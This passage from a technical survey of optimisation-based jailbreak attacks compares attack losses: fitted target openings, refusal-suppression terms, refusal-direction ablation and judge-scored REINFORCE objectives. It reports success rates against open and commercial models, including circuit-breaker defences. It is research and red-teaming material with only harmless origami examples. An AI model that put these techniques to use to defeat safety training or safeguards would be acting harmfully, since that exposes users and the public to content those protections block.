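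Using four openings instead of one clearly helped only on Llama-3.1, where it added 15 percentage points with short suffixes. Elsewhere the difference was at most about two points, so choosing the right opening mattered more than using several.

Most of the gain came from what followed the opening. With 20-token suffixes, only 24% of Llama-3's replies that were not refusals succeeded with the usual target, compared with 73% with four fitted openings. Refusals also fell from 46% to 26%, but that alone would have raised the success rate only to about 17%, and Zhu and colleagues measured 54%. On Gemma-2, refusals rose from 4% to 16%, but success still rose from 11% to 40% because far fewer replies were incomplete or off topic. Llama-2 still refused 68% of the time, which left more room for a better search to help.

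On the three newer models, doubling the suffix length barely helped with the usual target but added 8 to 15 points with one fitted opening. With four openings on Llama-3.1, it added only one point. A longer suffix helps a search reach its target, which is useful only if reaching the target leads to an answer.

The same judge helped choose the openings and scored the final attacks, so the results could partly reflect its mistakes. Zhu and colleagues rescored the whole-prompt attacks with three other judges, and the gains remained. On Llama-3, the success rate rose from 15% to 84% when scored by StrongREJECT and from 28% to 82% when scored by HarmBench. The new openings also raised AutoDAN's success rate from 5% to 78% on Llama-3, but only from 51% to 60% on Llama-3.1.

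### Why keep a target opening at all

AdvPrefix still optimises for an opening because, according to Zhu and colleagues, optimising for a harmful reply directly would take too much computation. Whether a reply is harmful often becomes clear only after hundreds of tokens, and methods that predict a model's later output from its internal state work only a few tokens ahead. GCG tries 512 candidate suffixes per step for 1,000 steps, so sampling 25 replies for each suffix would take 12.8 million replies per request. AdvPrefix instead samples 25 replies for each candidate opening before the search begins. After that, calculating the loss requires only the probabilities of the openings.

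Selecting the openings still takes a lot of computation, which Zhu and colleagues list as a limitation, although a tester can reuse the chosen openings for the same model and request. The selection also makes the attack depend on a judge. If the judge wrongly accepts a kind of reply, AdvPrefix will favour openings that lead to such replies, and the search will then aim for those openings. Nothing checks the replies themselves once the search begins, which is the objection in *ECHO*.

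The one outside comparison, *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (Xiu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), is much less favourable to AdvPrefix. It ran both targets for 300 steps on 100 AdvBench requests. On Llama-3, AdvPrefix succeeded on 25% of requests, against 42% for ordinary GCG, and took 23.2 hours instead of 16.1. AdvPrefix did better than ordinary GCG on Vicuna (33% against 27%), Mistral (37% against 22%) and, by two points, Qwen2.5. The shorter search may have hurt AdvPrefix if its openings take longer to reach, and the paper used a different judge.

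Their 42% for ordinary GCG on Llama-3 is also more than three times the rate that Zhu and colleagues found with a longer search. Such differences between papers are common. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) lists published success rates for GCG on Llama-2-7B that range from 23.7% to 88%. Zou and colleagues reported 56% for separate searches, which is below the top figure, so part of the spread probably reflects different set-ups. Comparing objectives within one paper is safer than comparing them across several.

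### Dropping superfluous constraints

*Guiding not Forcing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual loss is overconstrained and identifies two requirements that an attack does not need to meet.

The *response-pattern constraint* is the extra loss that comes from insisting on one opening when the model would begin a harmful reply in another way. If a is the opening that the model really gives when the attack works:

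pattern constraint = −log P(target | q + s) + log P(a | q + s)

Suppose an attacked origami chatbot begins its reply with "To fold a paper crane, take a square sheet" half the time and with "Here is how to fold a paper crane" 1% of the time. Targeting the second opening instead of the first adds log 50, or about 3.9, to the loss, even though the attack already works.

Yang and colleagues state the desired opening in the prompt, so that a compliant reply would naturally begin that way. To establish a normal range for the loss, they measured it on the first ten tokens of Llama-3's replies to harmless requests. The loss on GCG's fixed target stayed well above that range even after optimisation, but when the prompt stated the opening, the loss mostly fell within the range.

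The *token-tail constraint* comes from the later tokens of the target. Models differ in how they format the same content: Llama-3 likes to put "Step 1" in bold after a blank line, whereas Llama-2 writes it plainly. The usual loss penalises such differences even if they have no bearing on whether the model complies. If only the first k of m target tokens matter, the loss splits into two parts:

loss = −[log P(t₁) + … + log P(tₖ)] − [log P(tₖ₊₁) + … + log P(tₘ)]

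(Each probability depends on the request, the optimised text and the earlier tokens.) Yang and colleagues keep the first bracket and drop the second.

The universal text was optimised on 20 HarmBench requests and tested on 200, and the replies were scored with the HarmBench judge. The table gives the average success rate and standard deviation over three runs.

| Objective | Llama-3-8B (%) | Llama-2-7B (%) |
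|---|---|---|
| Both constraints kept | 31.5 ± 27.6 | 50.8 ± 14.7 |
| Only the tail constraint dropped | 25.8 ± 19.6 | 20.7 ± 7.6 |
| Only the pattern constraint dropped | 51.0 ± 25.3 | 81.7 ± 1.2 |
| Both dropped | 85.2 ± 0.3 | 77.8 ± 1.5 |

The pattern constraint was evidently the main limit on attack success. Dropping only the tail constraint did not help on either model and appears to have hurt on Llama-2. With the pattern constraint removed, dropping the tail constraint too made a large difference only on Llama-3. That difference is uncertain because a separate test on Llama-3 gave a success rate of 71.8%, not 51.0%, with the whole target counted.

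With the usual objective on Llama-3, three runs of the same attack gave very different results, so a single run could have made the model look either robust or weak. When both constraints were dropped, the runs gave almost identical results.

The baseline on Llama-3 already aimed for "Here is", so the improvement did not come only from replacing "Sure". Stating the opening in the prompt removes a demand, but it also gives the model an instruction. Yang and colleagues also placed the optimised tokens before the request instead of after it, since the first two target tokens were then enough to guide the search. Their 85% is therefore not directly comparable with the 70% that AdvPrefix reached using suffixes and a stricter judge.

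The looser objective also improved transfer. Text optimised on Llama-3 succeeded on seven other models 50.3% of the time on average, up from 18.4%. Much of the increase came from weakly defended models such as Vicuna, where success rose from 18% to 88%. On GPT-4 it rose only from 6% to 14%. The optimised text is still odd enough for a windowed perplexity filter to detect.

### Altered templates and reweighted tokens

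A simpler approach is to rewrite the standard opening by hand. Jia, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, insert a clause that describes the model's own answer as harmful. For the origami chatbot, the target might become "Sure, my answer breaks the origami rule, here is how to fold a paper crane". They expect a model that has generated this opening to be less likely to switch to a refusal.

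On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the new template alone raised success from 54% to 82% on 50 requests, with people checking the replies that had passed automatic tests. But the longer opening was harder to reach, and the average number of search steps rose from 510 to 955. AdvPrefix tries to balance these two effects. Jia and colleagues made up for the slower search by changing several suffix tokens at once and starting from a suffix that had worked on an easier request. With all three changes, success reached 100% in an average of 55 steps, not counting the search for that first suffix.

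A hand-written template may not suit every model. In Xiu and colleagues' comparison, this attack succeeded on 89% of requests to Vicuna but only 15% of those to Llama-3.

An attack can also keep the same target but weight its tokens differently. *Augmented Adversarial Trigger Learning* (Wang and Qi, 2025) presents ATLA, an attack that gives more weight to the target tokens that set the format of the reply. Those tokens are much the same for every request, and a suffix optimised on a single request and reply also worked on similar requests.

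### Imitating a model that complies

Thompson and Sklar replace most of the fixed target with the behaviour of a second model. They fine-tune a copy of the attacked model until it no longer refuses, and use this copy as a teacher. The teacher starts an answer to the plain request. The search then looks for a prompt that makes the original model predict each next token of that answer as the teacher does:

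imitation loss = −average over positions i of the sum over tokens v of P_teacher(v | q, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) × log P_model(v | q + s, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

If the teacher splits its probability equally between "Fold" and "Crease" as the next word, the original model scores best by doing the same, whereas a fixed target would reward only one of them. If the teacher always wrote the same opening, each sum would have a single term, −log P_model(tᵢ), and the loss would be the ordinary target loss averaged over its tokens. Another version of the attack compares the two models' internal activations instead of their predictions. Both versions still force the first few tokens of the reply.

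Thompson and Sklar turned to imitation because Llama-2 and Phi-3 often gave the forced opening and then refused, even when the loss was near zero. Searches for a fixed opening repeatedly produced prompts that contained part of the target and got the model to repeat it. Llama-2 was especially likely to refuse after repeating the target this way. Yang and colleagues deliberately put the opening in the prompt and still reached a 78% success rate on Llama-2, perhaps because their opening extends to the first step of the answer, past the point where the model tends to refuse.

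On AdvBench, with GPT-4o as the judge, the imitation attack succeeded on 96% of requests to Llama-2-7B and 93% of those to Llama-3-8B. Thompson and Sklar also made the search more flexible, allowed longer prompts and rewarded readability, so these rates do not isolate the effect of the new loss.

Zhu and colleagues call the idea inspiring but see two difficulties. There may be no prompt that makes the original model match the teacher, in which case the loss stops falling. If the teacher's answers vary widely, the search may also need many of them to represent the teacher's behaviour, whereas a fixed opening is a single target.

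### Choosing the target again during the search

AdvPrefix measures how likely an opening is before the search begins, but the model's likely openings may change as the search changes the suffix. Xiu and colleagues therefore choose a new target in every round. They sample replies to the current prompt, score them for harmfulness, relevance and other qualities, and use the opening of the highest-scoring reply as the target. If no reply is harmful enough, they sample more.

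Their attack succeeded within 30 rounds on 98% to 100% of requests to each of four models. COLD-Attack, which uses a similar optimiser with a fixed target, averaged 47%. Without a limit on the number of rounds, their attack succeeded on every request to each of 40 open models. GPT-OSS-20B took the most rounds, 65 on average.

The changing target probably explains only part of the gap. The attack also lengthens the suffix when progress stalls, and it scores a reply after every round and keeps the best, so it has many chances to succeed. The same qualities determine which replies become targets and whether an attack counts as successful, and Xiu and colleagues do not report how often human readers agreed with those scores.

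## Objectives that suppress refusal

The attacks in the previous section still steer the reply towards particular opening words, but a search can instead steer it away from a refusal. Compliant replies vary widely, while chatbots tend to refuse with a few stock phrases, such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". If a suffix makes those phrases unlikely, the model has to write something else, and the tester does not need to guess how a compliant reply would begin.

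*Don't Say No*, by Zhou and colleagues, presents an attack called DSN. They argue that refusals are easier to describe in a loss than harmful replies because refusals cover a much narrower range of text.

### The "Don't Say No" loss

The obvious way to discourage a phrase is to flip the sign of the usual target loss. If r is a refusal phrase, q the request and s the suffix, the search would then minimise log P(r | q + s). The drawback is that this loss has no lower limit, so it keeps falling as the phrase becomes less likely.

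DSN uses an *unlikelihood loss* instead. In its simplest form, for a single phrase, this is:

unlikelihood loss(s) = −log(1 − P(r | q + s))

The table compares the two for the chatbot that refuses origami questions.

| Probability of "I'm sorry" | Flipped target loss | Unlikelihood loss |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | −0.11 | 2.30 |
| 50% | −0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1% | −4.61 | 0.01 |
| One in a million | −13.8 | 0.000001 |
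| One in a trillion | −27.6 | almost 0 |

Cutting the probability of the refusal phrase from 90% to 50% matters a great deal to the tester, but it lowers the flipped loss by only 0.6. Cutting it from one in a million to one in a trillion lowers the loss by 13.8, even though the chatbot would practically never have written the phrase at either probability. If the search also had an affirmative target whose loss started at about 5, it could lower the total loss more by making an improbable refusal even less probable than by reaching the target. The unlikelihood loss falls most steeply when the refusal is likely, and levels off at zero as the refusal becomes improbable.

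DSN adds up such terms over a list of refusal phrases and keeps an affirmative target as well:

DSN loss(s) = weighted target loss(s) + α × refusal loss(s)

The number α sets the balance between the two parts. The weights in the first part address token shift, where a low average loss hides an unlikely first token. They are largest for the first token of the target and shrink along a cosine curve towards the end:

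weighted target loss(s) = −w₁ log P(t₁ | q + s) − … − wₘ log P(tₘ | q + s, t₁ … tₘ₋₁)

Suppose the target has ten tokens. One candidate suffix lowers the first token's loss by 0.5, and another lowers the loss of each of the other nine by 0.1. Under the ordinary loss, which weights all tokens equally, the second suffix is better because it lowers the total by 0.9 rather than 0.5. If the weights instead fall from 1 towards 0 along a cosine curve, the second suffix lowers the total by only about 0.45, so the first is better.

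The paper prints this formula with each weight inside the logarithm, multiplying the token's probability. Weights placed there would not affect the search, because the logarithm of a product is a sum, so they would add the same constant to every candidate's loss. Zhou and colleagues presumably meant the version above.

#### Results

Zhou and colleagues compared DSN with GCG using both refusal matching and the HarmBench judge, and concluded that DSN is the stronger attack. The HarmBench comparison is much more informative because DSN's loss lowers the probability of the kind of phrases that refusal matching searches for. DSN therefore partly optimises its refusal-matching score.

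DSN also differs from GCG in both its token weights and its refusal term, so either or both could explain a higher success rate. Zhou and colleagues tested several values of α, which bears on this question, but they give the results as plots without exact figures.

In the abstract of the version published in 2025, Zhou and colleagues report strong transfer to black-box models, whose weights the attacker can't see. However, the attack did not transfer to GPT-4, Claude or Gemini.

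### Refusing in Shakespearean English

Geiping and colleagues tried an objective that aimed only to suppress refusals. They searched for prompts that minimised the likelihood of a list of possible refusal messages. Llama-2 still refused, but in the style of Shakespeare, which satisfied the objective. One reply began, "Verily, I say unto thee, it is impossible for me to promote".

None of the listed messages was likely any more, so the objective had been met as specified. Refusal matching could also have counted such a reply as a successful attack, because the reply lacks the usual refusal phrases.

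This is the same fault as that of the affirmative prefix. If r is an opening phrase, 1 − P(r) is the total probability of all replies that don't begin with it, so:

unlikelihood loss(s) = −log of the sum of P(y | q + s) over every reply y that does not start with r

The ideal loss has the same form but sums over only harmful replies, whereas the unlikelihood loss sums over every reply except one kind of refusal. The unlikelihood loss therefore counts folding instructions with any opening, including those the target loss would miss, but also a poem about cranes, an empty reply and a refusal in other words, such as "Alas, I may not teach thee to fold".

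The prefix objective is both too narrow and misspecified. Suppressing refusal phrases removes the narrowness but makes the misspecification worse. For example, a suffix could lower the probability that the origami chatbot says "I'm sorry" from 95% to 1%, yet leave it refusing in archaic English 90% of the time and giving instructions only 9% of the time. The unlikelihood loss would still be about 0.01, close to the minimum of zero.

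A change of style is probably also easy for the search to find, because it makes every phrase on the list less likely at once while still letting the model refuse, as its training encourages it to. Adding phrases to the list would block particular wordings, but the model can always refuse in others.

DSN's affirmative term gives some protection against refusals that are not on the list, because it penalizes a reply that opens with "Verily" instead of "Sure, here is". But a chatbot could still write "Sure, here is how to fold a paper crane" and then decline in unlisted words, and both parts of the loss would be low.

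### The refusal direction

A refusal in unusual words may still look like a refusal inside the model. Language models process text in layers, and at each layer they represent every token by its activations, a list of often several thousand numbers. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared the average activations for harmful instructions with those for harmless ones:

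refusal direction = average activations for harmful instructions − average activations for harmless instructions

Suppose that activations consisted of two numbers, with an average of (5, 2) for harmful instructions and (1, 2) for harmless ones. The refusal direction would be the difference between the averages, (4, 0). Only the first number separates the two groups, so removing the direction means setting that number to zero and leaving the second unchanged. In a real model the direction involves all the numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

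Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. When they removed the direction from a model's activations, the model refused far fewer of the 100 harmful requests and often gave unsafe replies. They measured refusals by phrase matching and safety with Llama Guard 2, a classifier from Meta. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that the information could be dangerous.

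The results depended on the system prompt in some models. On HarmBench requests, editing the weights to permanently remove the direction succeeded 79.9% of the time on Llama-2 7B without a system prompt and 22.6% with the default one. On the 70-billion-parameter version, the success rate fell from 62.9% to 4.4%. Qwen 7B changed little, with 74.8% without the system prompt and 79.2% with it. GCG, which used a separate suffix for every request, succeeded 34.5% of the time on Llama-2 7B and 79.5% on Qwen 7B.

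These interventions require changing the model. A suffix attack can change only the prompt, but the prompt determines the activations. Arditi and colleagues also found that adversarial suffixes suppress the refusal direction as the model passes information from one token to the next. Universal suffixes that work on other models may do this especially well. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that transfer correlates strongly with how far a suffix pushes activations away from the refusal direction.

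### Adding the direction to the loss

If suffixes already suppress the refusal direction when the search rewards only an affirmative opening, rewarding that suppression directly might produce better suffixes. Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* after seeing an odd result with GCG. They had optimised one suffix for each of 50 AdvBench requests and then tried every suffix on every request.

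When each suffix was used only on the request it was optimised for, the attack succeeded 34% of the time on Llama-2 and 2% on Llama-3. The best single suffix, used on all 50 requests, succeeded 88% of the time on Llama-2 and 18% on Llama-3. Even a randomly chosen suffix did better on average than the one optimised for the request. A perfect search could not produce this pattern, because the suffix it found for a request would work at least as well on that request as any other suffix.

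Luck partly determines which of 50 suffixes does best, since repeated GCG runs with different random seeds gave very different results, but it doesn't explain why a random suffix did better than the matching one. Huang and colleagues suspect that the objective is partly responsible, and that widely effective suffixes suppress refusal in general rather than force a particular output.

Their objective, IRIS, has two parts:

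IRIS loss(s) = (1 − β) × target loss(s) + β × sum over activations h of (r · h)²

Here r is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, and r · h measures how strongly the activations h point along it. β sets the balance between the penalty and the rest of the loss. Squaring r · h gives the penalty a minimum of zero, so the search can't keep lowering the loss by pushing the activations further in the opposite direction. The unlikelihood loss also has a lower bound.

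IRIS also replaces "Sure, here is" with what the model itself writes when the researchers remove the refusal direction from its activations, so the target is a natural opening for that model.

The IRIS loss raised GCG's success rate on Llama-3 from 2% to 58%, with a separate suffix for each of 50 requests and Llama Guard 2 as the judge. With the refusal penalty but the usual "Sure, here is" target, the rate was about 50%, so most of the gain came from suppressing refusal rather than from the better-fitted opening.

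By contrast, AdvPrefix achieved a large gain on the same model by changing only the opening. The two tests used different judges and settings, so they do not show which change is more effective, but they suggest there is more than one way around whatever stops the standard objective from working on Llama-3.

#### Transfer to other models

Suffixes optimised on Llama-3 with the IRIS loss also transferred to other models much better than ordinary GCG suffixes. The success rate rose from 12% to 82% on Vicuna and from 8% to 90% on one version of Mistral, but only from 0% to 8% on Llama-2.

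Huang and colleagues then tested single universal prompts on 50 new requests, combining IRIS with GCG and with AutoDAN, an attack that evolves hand-written prompts. The table gives success rates in percent. The models marked RR have a defence known as circuit breakers, which is extra training that disrupts their internal processing when they start to produce harmful content.

| Attack | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Llama-3-RR | Mistral-RR |
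|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20 | 0 | 2 | – | – |
| GCG with IRIS | 86 | 30 | 22 | 74 | 90 |
| AutoDAN | 72 | 14 | 56 | 34 | 70 |
| AutoDAN with IRIS | 90 | 52 | 76 | 46 | 56 |

IRIS raised the success rate in every comparison except AutoDAN on Mistral-RR, where the rate fell from 70% to 56%. The highest rates on GPT-4 and GPT-4o came from prompts that started from human writing, so the objective only partly explains them. None of these commercial models is current.

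The best result on Llama-3-RR also depended on the requests. A universal IRIS prompt succeeded 25% of the time on HarmBench, which Huang and colleagues had not used to create the prompts. They compare this with a published 2.5% for GCG with full access to the model's weights.

#### What the judge may have missed

Huang and colleagues regard their success rates as lower bounds. IRIS sometimes led models to answer in another language or in code, and Llama Guard 2 missed two to three times as many harmful replies from IRIS as from the other attacks. Llama Guard 2 also tended to label fake news and inflammatory speeches as safe. When the researchers rescored replies to HarmBench requests with the HarmBench judge, the success rate rose from 44% to 56% on GPT-4o and from 58% to 73% on GPT-4o-mini, but fell from 32% to 26% on GPT-4.

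However, a success rate is a lower bound only if false positives are rare. Earlier tests of GCG found that judges often accept replies that are incomplete or about something else, and the IRIS penalty does nothing to rule these out. The refusal direction comes from comparing harmful requests with harmless ones. If a suffix made the origami chatbot interpret "crane" as a machine on a building site, its activations might look like those for any harmless question, and the penalty would be low even though the reply was useless. The target term discourages this, but only through the first words of the reply.

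A penalty on activations along the refusal direction should be harder to satisfy by merely changing the style of a refusal. A refusal in archaic language avoids the listed phrases, but if the model still represents the request as one to refuse, activations along that direction should remain high. This is a prediction, because Geiping and colleagues' experiment did not measure activations.

### Refusal before the first word

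The IRIS penalty applies to the model's activations for the prompt, before the model has written anything. It can therefore reflect refusal only if those activations already largely determine whether the model will refuse. *Refusal Before Decoding* (2026) tested this by training probes, small classifiers that take a model's activations at one layer and predict whether it will refuse. The study used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B (a model for classifying unsafe content) and Qwen-3.6-27B, focusing on probes in the first half of each model.

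Next, it used the probes to guide an attack, with a version of AutoDAN that scored candidate prompts with a probe instead of its usual objective. On the two smaller models, this version succeeded at least as often as ordinary AutoDAN, and probes in early layers cut the search time by roughly half. The time saving makes sense because a candidate only has to pass through the layers below the probe.

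Testers may prefer a probe's score to the target loss because it requires no assumption about how a refusal or an answer is worded. But a probe learns from examples, and a search may find prompts on which the probe is wrong. In that case, the candidates with the best scores most need checking with a judge.

### More than one direction

Later work suggests that refusal may involve more than one direction. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) removed between two and seven directions from each of eight models and compared the results with removing one. The table shows success rates on HarmBench for five of the models, rounded to whole percentages. GCG adds a suffix to the prompt, while the other two methods change the model's activations instead.

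| Model | GCG | One direction removed | Several directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 33 | 0 | 59 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2 | 15 | 88 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40 | 88 | 94 |
| Qwen-14B | 82 | 75 | 92 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5 | 39 | 96 |

Removing several directions worked better on all eight models. The comparison slightly favors this method because it uses the best number of directions for each model, but that can hardly explain the gap on Llama-3 or Gemma-2.

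In Zhu and colleagues' tests of GCG, Gemma-2 seldom refused outright and mostly changed the subject. With several refusal directions removed and no suffix in the prompt, it gave replies that counted as harmful 96% of the time, so its off-topic answers to GCG can't be due to an inability to answer. Either the suffix and the forced opening push the reply off topic, or changing the subject is a form of refusal that removing the directions also disables.

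*Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) found that removing one direction was enough to suppress refusal in the smaller Qwen3 models, but not in those with eight billion parameters or more. Qwen3-8B gave harmful replies to more than half the requests only after the researchers had removed at least three directions.

Model size cannot fully explain the results. In the table above, removing one direction worked far better on the older Qwen-14B than on Llama-3-8B, and Arditi and colleagues found a single effective direction in models of up to 72 billion parameters. How the direction is estimated also matters. On Llama-2-7B, Arditi and colleagues' version succeeded 22.6% of the time even with the system prompt, compared with 0% in the later comparison.

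*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that training a model on varied refusal openings can spread refusal over more dimensions and make it harder to remove by deleting one direction. The same training undermines DSN's assumption that refusals are few and predictable. A tester who penalised one direction in such a model could drive the penalty close to zero while the model still refused through the others. A low success rate would then be weak evidence of how the model would fare against a better objective.

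## Objectives scored by a judge

The losses described so far reward a particular opening or penalise signs of refusal, but none measures whether the reply answers the request. A judge can measure this, but it is usually used only after the search has finished. The attack by Geisler and colleagues uses a judge during the search. The chatbot writes a few replies to the current suffix, the judge scores them, and the search looks for changes to the suffix that make the high-scoring replies more likely.

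### The expected score

Let R(y) be the judge's score for a reply y, from 0 for harmless to 1 for harmful. With q for the request and s for the suffix, the attack tries to maximise:

expected score(s) = sum over every possible reply y of P(y | q + s) × R(y)

Suppose the chatbot that refuses origami questions declines half the time (score 0), gives a vague description 30% of the time (score 0.5) and gives full folding instructions 20% of the time (score 1). The expected score is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1, or 0.35. The formula has no term for how a response begins, so instructions count whatever their opening, and a refusal in Shakespearean English should score zero like any other refusal.

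A judge is calibrated if its scores can be read as probabilities, so that 80% of the replies it scores at 0.8 really are harmful. In that case R(y) is the probability that y is harmful, and:

expected score(s) = sum over y of P(y | q + s) × P(harmful | y) = P(harmful reply | q + s)

Maximising the expected score is then the same as minimising the ideal loss, which nobody can compute directly. With a judge like StrongREJECT, which scores how useful a reply would be, the expected score instead measures average usefulness. A suffix that always produces replies scored 0.5 gets the same expected score as one that produces a full answer half the time and a refusal otherwise. *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) accordingly describes the objective as maximising mean harm.

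Geisler and colleagues used the HarmBench judge, which answers yes or no. They turned its answer into a score by comparing the probability of "yes" with that of the most likely alternative:

R(y) = P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(most likely other answer)]

The score is above 0.5 exactly when the judge's answer is yes. The same formula would work with any other score between 0 and 1, and Geisler and colleagues suggest using it to search for factual errors or for knowledge that a model was supposed to have unlearned.

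### Getting a gradient without differentiating the text

GCG needs a gradient to propose changes to the suffix. With a fixed target, a program can compute that gradient from how a small change in the suffix would affect the target's probability. A judge scores text that the model has already sampled. A small change in the suffix alters the probabilities of the next words, but not the sampled reply or its score, so no gradient can pass from the score back to the suffix. An earlier attack by Wichers, Denison and Beirami avoided this problem by replacing the sampled tokens with continuous blends of tokens, then differentiating through both the chatbot and the judge.

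Geisler and colleagues use REINFORCE, a method that Ronald Williams published in 1992. It relies on the fact that the expected score changes smoothly with the suffix even though individual replies don't. Its gradient is:

sum over y of R(y) × gradient of P(y | q + s)

There are far too many replies to add up. But the gradient of log P is the gradient of P divided by P, so the gradient of P equals P times the gradient of log P. Substituting this gives a sum in which each reply is weighted by its own probability, which is an average over the replies the model would write:

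gradient of expected score = average over replies y of R(y) × gradient of log P(y | q + s)

A program can estimate an average from samples. It has the chatbot write a reply and the judge score it, then treats the reply as a fixed target and computes the gradient of its log-probability in the usual way. The program needs only a score from the judge, so it never differentiates through the judge.

REINFORCE usually trains a model by adjusting its weights. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, for example, derives the REINFORCE formula for models that learn to do research. A suffix attack changes only the prompt and leaves the model fixed.

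### The leave-one-out formula

Estimates from a few samples are noisy. If three replies score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the formula above would make all three more likely, although the tester would rather have more replies like the first and fewer like the third. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline from each score. Geisler and colleagues use the leave-one-out baseline, proposed by Kool and colleagues in 2019, which is the average score of the *other* replies. For K replies, the weight of reply i is:

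wᵢ = R(yᵢ) − (sum of the other K − 1 scores) / (K − 1)

In the example, the weights are 0.15, 0 and −0.15. *Long-MDR* (2026), which uses the formula to train research agents, explains that the baseline leaves out the reply's own score so that it is independent of that reply. Subtracting the baseline can then reduce the noise in the gradient estimate without changing its average.

The loss that the search minimises is:

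judge-based loss(s) = −[w₁ log P(y₁ | q + s) + … + w_K log P(y_K | q + s)]

Suppose the origami chatbot writes three replies to the current suffix. One gives folding instructions and scores 1. The other two, a refusal and a short history of paper, score 0. The weights are:

- **Instructions:** 1 − (0 + 0)/2 = 1
- **Refusal:** 0 − (1 + 0)/2 = −0.5
- **History of paper:** 0 − (1 + 0)/2 = −0.5

A new suffix that doubled the probability of the instructions and halved the probability of each of the other two replies would lower the loss by 2 × log 2, or about 1.4. A suffix that doubled all three probabilities would leave the loss unchanged.

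If all three replies scored 0, or all three scored 1, every weight would be 0 and the search would have nothing to guide it. Geisler and colleagues therefore add an imaginary fourth reply with a score of 0.1. Three refusals then each get a weight of about −0.03, which pushes the search slightly away from them, and three successes each get 0.3.

With a negative weight, as with the flipped target loss for refusal phrases, the loss keeps falling as an unwanted reply becomes ever less likely. This drawback matters less here because the search samples new replies at every step. A refusal that has become very improbable will rarely be sampled again, while a refusal in new words will be sampled, score 0 and get its own negative weight. A list of refusal phrases written in advance can't adapt in this way.

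#### The prefix loss as a special case

The judge-based loss reduces to the ordinary target loss if the program, instead of sampling replies, always uses the single text "Sure, here is" and gives it a score of 1. With no other replies to average, the baseline is 0 and the weight is 1, so the loss becomes −log P("Sure, here is" | q + s). Geisler and colleagues therefore describe the affirmative-prefix objective as a biased estimate of their own. It is biased because it scores one fixed text, which the model may never write, instead of the model's actual replies.

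### One step of the search

Sampling replies for every candidate suffix would take far too long, which is why Zhu and colleagues kept a target opening. The judge-based attack avoids most of this work by sampling replies only for the current suffix at each step and having the judge score them. It then compares all 512 candidates by how likely each would make those replies. This requires no further sampling or judging, but if a candidate would lead to a completely different harmful answer, its ranking won't reflect that until the search has adopted the candidate and sampled from it.

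With so few samples, the choice of replies matters a great deal. Early in an attack on a well-trained chatbot, almost every sampled reply is a refusal, so random sampling would rarely find anything to aim for. Geisler and colleagues use up to four replies:

- a seed, which is normally the usual affirmative prefix, often extended by the model itself
- the greedy reply
- one randomly sampled reply
- a harmful reply from earlier in the same attack, once there is one

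The seed gets a score of at least 0.5 whatever the judge's verdict, so the attack starts out partly aiming for "Sure, here is". It shifts towards the model's own harmful replies as they appear. In the Llama-3-8B attack described earlier, a random reply was harmful ten steps before the greedy reply was, and the search kept it as an example to aim for.

These choices also make the loss a biased estimate of the expected score. REINFORCE gives the right gradient on average only if the replies are sampled from the model in proportion to their probabilities, and three of these four are not. Geisler and colleagues say they could have corrected much of this bias but didn't because the estimate worked well.

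### Results on five models

The main test used 200 HarmBench requests and counted an attack as successful if the HarmBench judge accepted the greedy reply. It paired each objective with two search methods, GCG and projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD represents each position in the prompt as an adjustable mixture of tokens. It shifts all the mixtures at once along the gradient, keeps them close to single tokens, and converts them into real tokens to test the result. The table gives success rates in percent.

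| Model | GCG, prefix | GCG, judge-based | PGD, prefix | PGD, judge-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57 | 88 | 56 | 82 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63 | 87 | 54 | 84 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 56 | 17 | 22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35 | 73 | 57 | 69 |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86 | 95 | 87 | 94 |

The judge-based loss did better than the prefix loss in all ten comparisons. With GCG, the success rate rose from 35% to 73% on Llama 3 8B, from 32% to 56% on Llama 2 7B, and from 63% to 87% on Gemma 1.1 7B. The gain was proportionally larger on a version of Llama 3 with the circuit-breaker defence. Some successful replies began with a refusal before answering, which the prefix loss would never have rewarded.

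The improvement was small for PGD on Llama 2, where the success rate rose only from 17% to 22%. That is a difference of about ten requests out of 200, and each attack ran only once, so chance could account for much of it. Geisler and colleagues don't explain the result. One possible reason is that the attack learns most from harmful replies it has already found, and it will find few if Llama 2 rarely complies. GCG did better than PGD on Llama 2 with either loss.

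On Llama 3, PGD reached 57% with the ordinary prefix, compared with 35% for GCG. This 22-point gain from changing the search was more than half as large as the gain GCG got from changing the loss. A comparison of only prefix-based GCG and judge-based PGD could not have separated the two effects.

#### Comparison with a better opening

Geisler and colleagues also ran GCG on Llama 3 with openings chosen by AdvPrefix.

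| Loss | Seed or target | Success on Llama 3 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix | Usual opening | 35 |
| Prefix | AdvPrefix opening | 70 |
| Judge-based | Usual opening | 73 |
| Judge-based | AdvPrefix opening | 81 |

A well-chosen fixed opening did nearly as well as the judge-based loss on this model. The evidence that a judge must guide the search is therefore weaker than the jump from 35% to 73% suggests, at least for a model without an added defence. The two ideas can also be combined, since the attack benefits from a seed that the model can be made to write. The result is much more favourable to AdvPrefix than the comparison by Xiu and colleagues, in which it did worse than the usual opening on the same model.

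### Which parts of the attack matter

Using GCG on Llama 3 8B, Geisler and colleagues added replies to the loss one at a time to find out which were necessary. The two columns show success rates when the judge read 128 or 512 tokens.

| Replies in the loss | 128 tokens (%) | 512 tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|
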